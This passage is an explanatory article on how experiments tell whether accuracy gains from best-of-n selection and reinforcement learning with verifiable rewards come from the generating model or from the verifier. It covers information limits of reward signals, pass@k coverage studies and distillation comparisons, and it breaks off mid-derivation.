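# How experiments tell whether knowledge came from the generator or from the verifier

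## What does it mean to say the generator or the verifier holds the knowledge?

A language model writes an answer by drawing one fragment of text after another from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Developers make use of this variation by adding a verifier, which is any component that judges candidate answers. They use its judgements either to pick one of several answers or to train the model towards answers that scored well. Both uses count as guidance and tend to raise accuracy, but a higher score does not show whether the knowledge behind it was in the model that wrote the answers (the generator) or in the verifier.

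One question in a test of factual recall is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, and the expected answer is Volvo Buses, though "Volvo" also counts as correct. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put the question to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. The probability of "BMW" was 76% and that of "Volvo" was 1.2%, so the model usually fails if it is asked once. If it answers a hundred times, the chance that "Volvo" appears at least once is about 70%. When it does appear, a verifier that has the correct answer on file will select it, and the user will see "Volvo".

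At least four explanations fit that success. In recall, the model may have already stored the fact that Volvo makes this bus, but the better-known engine kept it from producing that fact until it received guidance. In derivation, the model may have stored nothing about the bus and worked out the answer, which is easy here because a maker's name usually comes before the name of its product. In injection, the verifier had the fact and passed it to the generator, which now holds something it did not hold before. The fourth explanation is luck, where the model made several guesses and the verifier kept one that happened to be right.

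Recall is hard to distinguish from derivation. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it had to answer at once. It got the name right after writing out the list of kings, and also when the researchers gave it the earlier kings and again had it answer at once. Counting to the tenth king is derivation, but the model still has to recall his name. The same model dated Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame to 2019, but gave the correct year, 2018, after a stretch of meaningless filler text. Filler supplies no premises, so we can't credit the correct answer to written reasoning. But the two answers are only a year apart and both could be guesses, so the correction is weak evidence of memory too.

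Injection and luck differ in what the generator holds afterwards. If a verifier with an answer key picks one lucky guess out of a hundred, the user gets a right answer because of the key, but the generator has learned nothing and would still be guessing without it. If training rewards the same guess often enough, the generator comes to give it reliably, and the verifier's knowledge has then been injected into the generator.

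Philosophers generally don't count a lucky guess as knowledge, though they disagree about why. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical definitions and asks how each would apply to a language model. Crispin Sartwell holds that a guess is not a belief, because beliefs cohere with other beliefs. Robert Nozick holds that a guess is not knowledge because nothing justifies it. Sartwell's view suggests a practical check, which is that a model that knows who makes the B58 should also get the reworded question right and should not then describe the vehicle as a car engine. Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out*, prefer a definition that a computer can calculate. They pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and count the share of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher. The B58 question had two correct candidates and four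 wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The model ranked three of them correctly when each answer was scored by the model's probability of producing it. Knowledge in this sense comes in degrees and depends on how one gets the score from the model.

### Selection and training

The base model is the generator as it was before the guidance under study. It need not be a raw model fresh from its first training on text, as long as the comparison isolates the guidance. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from raw models for mathematics but from models that already follow instructions for programming, because the public training recipes start there.

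Best-of-n selection is the simpler kind of guidance. The generator produces n answers, the verifier scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The generator's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model's weights. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models after pretraining. *Tulu 3* took the existing method of training on human preferences and replaced the learned preference model with a function that checks the answer. A correct answer earns a reward, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward.

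Many RLVR experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In each training step, the current model answers the same question several times. Each answer, together with any reasoning before it, is called a rollout. The verifier scores every rollout, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens in rollouts that scored above average more probable and the tokens in those that scored below average less probable. To keep the step small, GRPO caps how much a single update can exploit a change in probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

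Suppose a group of five rollouts on the B58 question contains one "Volvo" and four wrong answers, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right rollout gets a push of +2 and each wrong one a push of −0.5. If all five are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question contributes no push. If each try has a 1.2% chance of producing "Volvo", a group of five contains at least one about 6% of the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of five for factual questions. With the 64 rollouts per question used in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure would be 54%.

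Those percentages are a small example of a common measure called pass@k, or coverage, which is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Unlike best-of-n accuracy, pass@k does not depend on whether a verifier can find the correct answer among the samples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the share of questions on which the verifier's pick is right.

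Training that makes existing knowledge easier to express is elicitation. Training after which the generator holds a new fact is knowledge injection. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the distinction a mathematical form. When training maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model, the ideal result is

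q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability of answer y to question x, R is the reward, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With rewards of 1 and 0, training multiplies the odds of a right answer against a wrong one by exp(1/β). "Volvo" starts at odds of about 1 to 63 against "BMW". A β of 0.24 brings the two level, and anything smaller puts "Volvo" ahead. So a large jump in accuracy is compatible with nothing more than reweighting.

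If a model gave an answer zero probability, no reward could raise that probability. Strictly speaking, language models give every answer some probability, so Li and Liu use a looser notion, the "accessible support", which is everything the model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Reweighting within that set is elicitation, and changing the set is what they call capability creation. Capability creation includes new chains of reasoning even when they contain no new facts. The boundary of the set depends on the stated budget, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

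### What a verifier can hold

A verifier may hold the answer itself. This is usual for factual questions, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists database lookup as the standard check. A language model acting as judge can also be given the answer. On several factual tests in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the judge receives the question, the candidate answer and the true answer, and only has to reply yes or no. It serves as an answer key that tolerates differences of wording, so its own knowledge of the subject hardly matters.

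Other verifiers hold a way to test answers. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, and whoever wrote the tests need not have written a program that passes them. A proof checker such as Lean holds something more general, the rules of valid inference, which it applies to any formal proof without storing a proof of the theorem.

The last kind of verifier is a model that has learned to estimate quality. A reward model typically starts as a language model, gets a small extra layer that outputs a number, and learns from pairs of responses to give the preferred one the higher number. A language model that judges answers without an answer key is also this kind of verifier. These verifiers often approve wrong answers. They also make it harder to tell where knowledge came from, because a reward model was pretrained on a great deal of text and may have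 picked up facts that the generator lacks, without anyone intending it.

Being able to check an answer doesn't guarantee being able to produce it. A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. A proposed trip is easy to check by following it to see whether each step uses an existing link and whether any point is missed or repeated. Finding such a trip is, as far as anyone knows, very hard in large networks. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that a single language model can check answers it can't produce. They score an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began. They prove that these scores can rank every right answer above every wrong one even when the chance of producing a right answer has grown by no more than a constant factor.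 They also trained a small model on the Hamiltonian cycle task. On new networks, it distinguished real cycles from false ones 99.3% of the time but never produced a real one.

No such procedure exists for bare facts. A verifier can't tell from the word "Volvo" alone that it is the correct answer, so it must either have the fact from somewhere or judge by how plausible the answer seems. This is why injection is a serious possibility for factual questions, whereas Lean cannot supply a proof it does not have, though its verdicts can still steer a search towards one.

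### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can intervene in four ways: sample the base model many more times, replace real facts with invented ones that only the verifier has, weaken the verifier, or remove it afterwards. The table gives the predictions for a trained generator.

| Explanation | Base model sampled more | Fact invented | Verifier no longer has the fact | Verifier removed after training |
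|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Right answer turns up more often than guessing allows | No gain | Gain can survive, thanks to training on other facts | Gain stays and extends to facts the verifier never judged |
| Derivation | Right answer turns up, mostly when the model may reason first | Gain only if the fact follows from known ones | Gain can survive, thanks to training on similar questions | Gain stays and extends to questions with similar steps |
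| Injection | No better than guessing | Gain appears | No gain; a wrong key teaches the wrong answer | Gain stays, but only for facts the verifier judged |
| Luck | Right answer turns up at the rate of guessing | Same gain as for real facts that are equally easy to guess | Back to guessing | Back to guessing |

The first column should be compared with the rate expected from guessing. A model that picked at random among eighty vehicle makers would name Volvo 1.25% of the time, about as often as Gemma did, so finding "Volvo" in a large sample is weak evidence that the model remembered it. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of tries, even random strings of text would contain the right answer. A missing answer is inconclusive too. The fuller answer "Volvo Buses" never appeared in a thousand tries, which might mean that the model lacked it or only that the model seldom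 phrases the answer that way.

Invented facts seem to make the cleanest test because the generator cannot already know them, but the wording of the question must not give away the answer. If a made-up bus were named after its made-up maker, the model could copy the maker's name from the question, and its correct answer would look like knowledge injected by the verifier. A result in which the generator does not improve is also ambiguous, because a right-or-wrong verdict may carry too little information to transmit a fact even when the verifier holds it.

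Weakening a verifier can mean depriving it of knowledge, as in the table, or making its verdicts noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes noise by the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers (false positives) and the rate at which it rejects right ones (false negatives). With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 30%, a right answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Right answers earn more on average as long as the two rates add up to less than 100%. Training averages over many verdicts, so recall and injection can both tolerate a fair amount of random noise, and an experiment that only adds noise will have difficulty distinguishing them. Removing the fact from the verifier, or giving it a wrong answer key, separates them better.

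Selection is much more sensitive to noise. Of a thousand answers to the B58 question, about 12 would be "Volvo". A verifier that accepts every right answer and only 5% of wrong ones would approve those 12 and about 49 wrong ones, so a random pick from the approved answers would be right about one time in five. An experimenter can learn about the verifier's errors from a drop like that, but not about what the generator knew.

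The last column also applies only to training. Best-of-n doesn't change the weights, so removing the verifier restores the old behaviour under all four explanations. After training, the informative comparison is between facts the verifier judged and held-out facts that appeared in no training question. A gain on only the judged facts suggests injection, or at least memorised training answers, but a gain that extends to held-out facts needs another explanation. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so a single gain may well include both kinds.

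## How much can a right-or-wrong verdict tell a generator?

Information theory sets an upper limit on how much information a verifier can pass to a generator. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely. If a gain requires more bits than the verdicts could deliver, the remaining information came from somewhere else, most plausibly the generator.

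### A single verdict

If a sampled answer is correct with probability p, a right-or-wrong verdict on it carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is one bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.011 bits at p = 0.001. An acceptance at p = 0.001 is a big surprise and carries about 10 bits, but it comes only once in a thousand tries. Each rejection carries 0.0014 bits. On the B58 question, where Gemma answered "Volvo" 1.2% of the time, the average is 0.09 bits per verdict. Giving the model the answer outright would deliver 6.4 bits.

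A training update based on one right-or-wrong verdict can give the model at most one bit of new information about the answer key, even if the update changes billions of weights. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) has a short proof. The model writes its rollout before the verifier judges it, so the rollout contains nothing about the key that the model did not already have. The training algorithm then computes the update from the rollout and the verdict, and this computation cannot add information about the key beyond the verdict's one bit.

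Verdicts on the same question also carry overlapping information. Suppose the question has one right answer and a group of K rollouts contains M different final answers. The verifier can return only M + 1 patterns of verdicts, one for each answer that might be right and one for the case where all are wrong. The verdicts therefore carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits, which is never more than log₂(K + 1). For five rollouts the maximum is 2.6 bits, compared with five bits if the verdicts were independent. If four of the rollouts answer "BMW" and one answers "Volvo", the maximum drops to 1.6 bits.

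Even these figures are generous, because this kind of verifier can only test one complete answer at a time. With 1,024 equally likely answers, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions would find the right one by halving the possibilities each time. Yueksel (2026) proves in *Verification with Transfer* that a learner limited to checking complete answers needs 1,023 checks to be certain. After n checks, its chance of success is at most the combined probability of the n + 1 most likely answers, because it can test n answers and then guess one more. In this example, a hundred checks would give it a chance of just under 10%.

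The chance of success after a check depends heavily on the probabilities the generator gave each answer beforehand. If it gave three answers probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, checking the most likely one would bring its chance of success to 90%. So with the same verifier, a generator whose first guess is usually right will succeed more often.

### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n selection changes the distribution of answers that the user sees. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers drawn from the new distribution.

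To see how large it can get, suppose that the verifier gives every answer a different score and that each answer is individually very rare. Let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the base model's probability that lies on lower-scoring answers. For a single sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, which gives

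KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. At n = 128 the formula gives 3.9 nats, or 5.6 bits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression, which researchers had long quoted as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and that the gap can be large when some answers are common. The paper's example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds one bit, however many samples the verifier chooses from, while the formula grows without limit. On the B58 question, using an answer key to choose among 128 samples would raise the probability of "Volvo" from 1.2% to 79%, a divergence of 4.3 bits. No number of samples could raise the divergence above 6.4 bits.

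The bound limits the verifier's influence, which is different from its knowledge. A verifier that ranked answers alphabetically could move the distribution just as far as a perfect judge. Selecting from n samples also can't raise any single answer's probability more than n-fold, because its chance of appearing among n samples is at most n times its chance of appearing in one.

### Training as reweighting

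When training maximises reward minus a KL penalty, the ideal result is the formula that Li and Liu use, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to p₀·exp(R/β). The derivation is short. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

(average of R under π) − β · KL(π‖p₀).

Call the proposed solution q, and let Z be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. Then R = β·log(q·Z/p₀), and substituting this turns the objective into

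β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is π = q.

This is why no reward can raise an answer's probability if it starts at zero. The exponential would be multiplying zero, and giving the answer any probability would make the KL penalty infinite.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If "Volvo Buses" was a hundred times rarer than "Volvo" before training, it stays a hundred times rarer afterwards. The total probability of a correct answer can only rise, so pass@k can't fall at any k.

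A long run of failures doesn't mean that the probability of success is zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that a model that fails all 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. Under the formula, a β of one eighth would raise the probability of such a rare answer to slightly above one half. But the formula assumes that the reward of every possible answer is known, whereas training provides rewards only for answers that have been sampled.

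### What shared weights change

The formula also treats each question separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes "Volvo" more likely on the B58 question can therefore improve or worsen the answers to questions that no verifier judged.

Wu and colleagues found signs of the harmful kind. They compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with RLVR, with its base model, typically drawing thousands of samples per question from each. The trained model solved 48 benchmark questions that the base model missed, but it missed 175 that the base model solved. Some of those losses are probably due to chance, because a rare success may not recur in a new set of samples. But exact reweighting should produce at least as many gains as losses.

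*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the helpful kind. The researchers froze the roughly 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, which adjust the whole network through fixed matrices. They used 7,500 school-level word problems from GSM8K, with four rollouts per problem and three passes, for a total of about 90,000 verdicts. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose from 76% to 91%.

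Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Everything the verdicts contributed to the final model has to fit in that space, apart from any influence they had on the researchers' choice of settings such as the learning rate. Picking one vehicle maker out of eighty takes 6.3 bits, so 208 bits could hold about 33 such facts, but not the solutions to a whole test set. Nearly all of the knowledge behind the gain must therefore have been in the frozen model. The size of the gain is less certain. Under a different evaluation set-up, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and a 13-number update raised that to 91.8%, so part of the larger jump may reflect how the model presented its answers.

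Even with shared weights, a generator must still find right answers, at least in the worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. They assume each question has one correct response and that some setting of that layer separates the correct response from the wrong ones by a clear margin. If the base model gives the correct response to a new question with probability α, the number of verdicts needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/α.

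Where the base model does no better than chance, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the response. For a six-token response with ten options per token, α is one in a million. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this exponential dependence on length if it receives verdicts only on complete answers, but a method that receives verdicts on partial answers can. Their proof concerns specially constructed problems, and real questions may share more structure that training can use.

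Related tasks can supply some of the missing information. In Yueksel's setting, when all answers start out equally likely, each well-placed bit from a related task halves the number of checks needed. But a learner may fail to use those bits. Yueksel trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on puzzles of this kind. Within fixed training budgets, the transformer used all the supplied information on a small version of the puzzle and none of it on a larger version.

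### Counting the bits in a training run

The best-known estimate for a whole run comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains small add-on matrices. Thinking Machines found that even the smallest add-on, about three million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, learned mathematics from verdicts as well as full training did.

Thinking Machines had expected this because it estimated that each episode (one rollout and its reward) provides roughly one bit. Its run on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so by that estimate it provided about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, which gives about 5.3 million bits. The LoRA result is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it, because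 the add-on had so much spare capacity that it could have absorbed several times as much information.

One bit per rollout is an overestimate when each question has a single right answer. By the group bound in *sft v rl*, 32 rollouts on one problem carry at most five bits, so one pass over the MATH problems provides at most about 50,000 bits. The same calculation lowers the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to about 1.4 million bits. But 50,000 bits would be enough to identify which of eighty makers built each of about 8,000 vehicles, so counting the bits in a whole run can't rule out knowledge injection.

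In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares how much information a model can get from verdicts and from pretraining. He estimates that each token of text provides about three bits during most of pretraining. A verdict provides at most one bit, and a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before receiving one. An agent on a long task may write a million. Ord adds that these bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about success at a task may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a forum comment.

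The comparison looks worse for weak models. Suppose that each tenfold rise in accuracy takes about the same amount of compute, as the scaling laws of pretraining suggest. A model that starts with 1 correct answer in 100,000 would then use three fifths of its training compute below 1% accuracy, where a verdict carries less than a tenth of a bit of information.

Yet training on verdicts can markedly improve a strong model within a few hundred steps. This is possible because choosing between behaviors the model already has takes little information, however complex those behaviors are. Suppose a base model works carefully through half of its attempts and guesses on the rest. Learning which habit to prefer takes about one bit, although describing how to work carefully might take many thousands. Pretraining delivers far more bits than verdicts do, but most of them have little to do with the task.

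Morris and colleagues make the related argument that a model trained on worked solutions has to absorb the wording along with the method. With 13 trainable parameters, training on worked solutions reached 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for training on verdicts. However, the model did not write the worked solutions itself, so their unfamiliar style may explain some of the difference.

A few well-targeted bits of feedback can improve a base model a lot only if it already produces some answers worth selecting. A large gain from a small number of verdicts is therefore good evidence that most of the knowledge was in the generator. After a long run with many verdicts per question, the bit count is much weaker evidence of where the knowledge came from.

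### What a perfect proof checker leaves out

A verdict gives information only about the property it tests. A proof checker such as Lean certifies that a statement follows from the axioms, but plenty of valid statements are worthless. For example, in *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) generated and machine-checked an elaborate identity, involving the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function, that reduces to 1 + 1 = 2.

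Their main setting has an infinite set F of valid statements, with an infinite subset H of valuable ones. The generator can query a perfect checker on whether any statement belongs to F, and it receives an endless list of examples that eventually includes everything in H. It is not given F and H, only a countable collection of candidate pairs that contains the true one. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always outputs exactly the valuable statements not yet on the list.

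Li and colleagues prove that, for this goal, the checker helps only to identify F. Two candidates for H that share the same F get identical answers to every query, so the checker gives zero bits about which one is right. The generator has to work that out from the examples. Whether it can depends on the same condition with or without a checker, that each candidate H contains a finite sample that no smaller candidate inside it contains.

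The theorem holds even if the generator has unlimited computing power and time. It would not apply if each F had only one possible H, because identifying F would then also identify H.

The checker does help with a weaker goal, covering every unseen valuable statement without outputting anything false. With a checker, a generator can always do this by outputting every valid statement it has not yet seen. Li and colleagues construct a collection for which no generator can succeed without one. The checker lets a generator avoid false statements, but the generator may still have to output many trivial ones. In another of their constructions, the examples cover only a fifth of the valuable statements. A generator that outputs only finitely many trivial statements can guarantee coverage of at most 10% of the valuable ones. If it outputs infinitely many, even at a rate that shrinks towards zero,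 it can reach 90%.

When a theorem is fixed in advance, the checker's verdict is still informative, because the only open question is whether the proof works. But someone has usually already decided that the theorem is worth proving. That decision enters training through the choice of problems, so a count of the bits in the verdicts doesn't include it.

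## Could the base model already produce the answer if sampled often enough?

If guidance only makes existing answers more common, the base model should catch up with the guided model when it gets more attempts. To test this with a coverage curve, the experimenter samples n answers per question from each model, grades them all, and plots pass@k against k. Pass@k is ordinary accuracy at k = 1 and coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among all n samples, at k = n.

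Drawing only k answers per question would give a noisy estimate, so researchers draw more and use all of them. If c of the n answers are right, a random group of k of them contains no right answer with probability C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for the question is therefore

1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k),

and averaging it over all questions gives one point on the curve.

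Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right twice. Of the 120 possible groups of three answers, 56 contain neither right answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This estimator is unbiased because any three of ten independent answers are a fair set of three attempts. Using the 20% success rate directly gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. That method is too low on average because it amounts to drawing with replacement, and a group that repeats an answer contains fewer than three separate attempts.

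When k equals n, all the sampled answers form a single group, so the estimate is 1 if any of them is right and 0 otherwise. This makes the right end of the curve the noisiest part, and most of the argument is about that end. On a competition exam with 30 questions, a single rare success moves the curve by 3.3 percentage points.

Averages can also hide changes in which questions a model solves. Wu and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter base model and its RLVR-trained version each solved 12 questions on a 50-question language test, but only 10 were the same. Careful studies therefore compare the sets of solved questions as well as the curves.

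### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions of each that the SimpleRLZoo project had trained. The project used GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets and rewarded only correct final answers. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, a 30-question American competition. They also tested two pairs of models on programming and one pair on mathematics with images.

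Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, was 0.6, and answers could run to 16,384 tokens. The models generated 128 samples per question on most of the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 per question on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions.

The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models passed them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind as k increased.

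The base model also solved nearly every question that the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 questions, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a range of about 50 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23, including all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

To see how coverage changes during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and kept 821 others for testing. The figures are percentages.

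| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage fell by two points. On the test problems, accuracy rose by only about three points and coverage fell by more than four. Much of the later improvement was therefore specific to problems the model had trained on.

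Yue and colleagues also define a sampling-efficiency gap, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. It measures how much of the base model's coverage training has not yet turned into first-try accuracy. They trained the same base model with six RLVR algorithms, and the gap on the test problems was between 41 and 45 points for all of them. The best algorithm raised first-try accuracy from 10% to 28%, less than a third of the way to the base model's 69% coverage.

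### Checks on the base model's successes

A base model can reach a right final answer through bad reasoning or a lucky guess, and a large k gives it many chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable questions, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such questions and produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning on 23.

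For AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of the hardest. After they set aside one ambiguous case, it had a sound solution for five of the remaining six. The trained model solved six, four of them soundly. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model was guessing more than the trained one.

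Another possible explanation is that the trained model falls behind at large k only because it repeats itself, since RLVR usually makes a model's output less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output had the same entropy (a measure of randomness) as the base model's. On AMC 2023 this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap.

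They also tested whether the trained model's solutions were unusual for the base model. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from each model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses, so the trained model's responses were quite typical of the base model's output.

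This is weaker evidence than the curves because it covers two problems and because an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%, yet the base model would almost never sample it.

### Distillation as a positive control

A test that finds no expansion is convincing only if it can detect expansion when it occurs. Yue and colleagues checked this using distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and with the RLVR-trained Oat-Zero-7B. The distilled model's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k. The test can therefore detect new abilities, at least when a model learns them from a stronger model's written solutions.

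The distilled model and the RLVR model had learned from different data, so that comparison is rather loose. Wu and colleagues ran a tighter one by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single dataset, DeepMath-103K, once on worked solutions and once with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm. At k = 256, training on solutions maintained or raised coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. With one attempt, DAPO led on Minerva by 41% to 36%. With 256 attempts, the model trained on solutions reached 67%, the base model 63% and the DAPO model 55%.

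*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the contrast to the source of the training examples. Distillation and search give the student solutions that it would rarely have sampled itself, while RLVR without outside exploration mainly reweights solutions that the student already samples.

### Longer training

The strongest challenge to Yue and colleagues comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), an Nvidia project. Its developers argued that earlier experiments had stopped after a few hundred steps, before new abilities could develop. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned long-form reasoning by distillation. The training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with 16 or 32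 rollouts per problem, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep the model from getting stuck, the developers periodically replaced the reference copy that limits how far it can drift.

First-try scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from answer formatting rather than reasoning. The puzzles required answers inside special tags, but the base model kept putting them in the box normally used for mathematics answers. It therefore scored badly even on simple arithmetic, and more sampling would not have helped much while it kept using the wrong format.

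Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models with much larger budgets of 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics, up to 2,048 on most other benchmarks, and up to 16,384 on puzzles. They also rewrote the puzzle prompts and made the grader accept more answer formats. The second ProRL model gained 48 benchmark questions over its base, but only nine were in mathematics, where it lost 62. The first ProRL model gained no questions on Minerva and lost 22.

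The puzzle results were mixed. On a hard version of graph colouring, in which linked points must get different colours, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles on the first try and the base model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts both solved all of them, so training had only made the model more reliable at finding answers the base model could already reach. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first try and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

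On three puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest sampling budget: a graph-colouring task with 20 points, a task that involved transforming a row of digits by an unstated rule, and the boxnet planning task. These results are the best evidence that RLVR alone extended what the model could solve in practice. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could do the individual steps but rarely combined them all correctly, or that it still had trouble writing a complete answer in the required form.

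*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) develops the idea about combining steps. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million tries. If training raises the reliability of each step to 80%, it succeeds about once in 87. Given 256 attempts (k = 256), the model would go from almost never solving the problem to solving it 95% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

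More rollouts per question might also prevent some of the losses. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took the second ProRL model after 3,000 steps, when its progress had stalled, and raised the number of rollouts from 16 to 512. The model's mathematics scores started rising again. The paper attributes the stall to correct answers that appear in none of the rollouts, which can lose probability when training rewards other answers. An answer with a 1% probability is absent from all 16 rollouts 85% of the time, but from all 512 less than 1% of the time. The result suggests that some apparent limits of RLVR come from using too few rollouts, although higher accuracy doesn't by itself show wider coverage.

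### Does coverage shrink first and grow later?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides by assigning them to different stages of training. They analyse the choice of a single token. The expected change in the score that the model gives to token v is proportional to

π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)],

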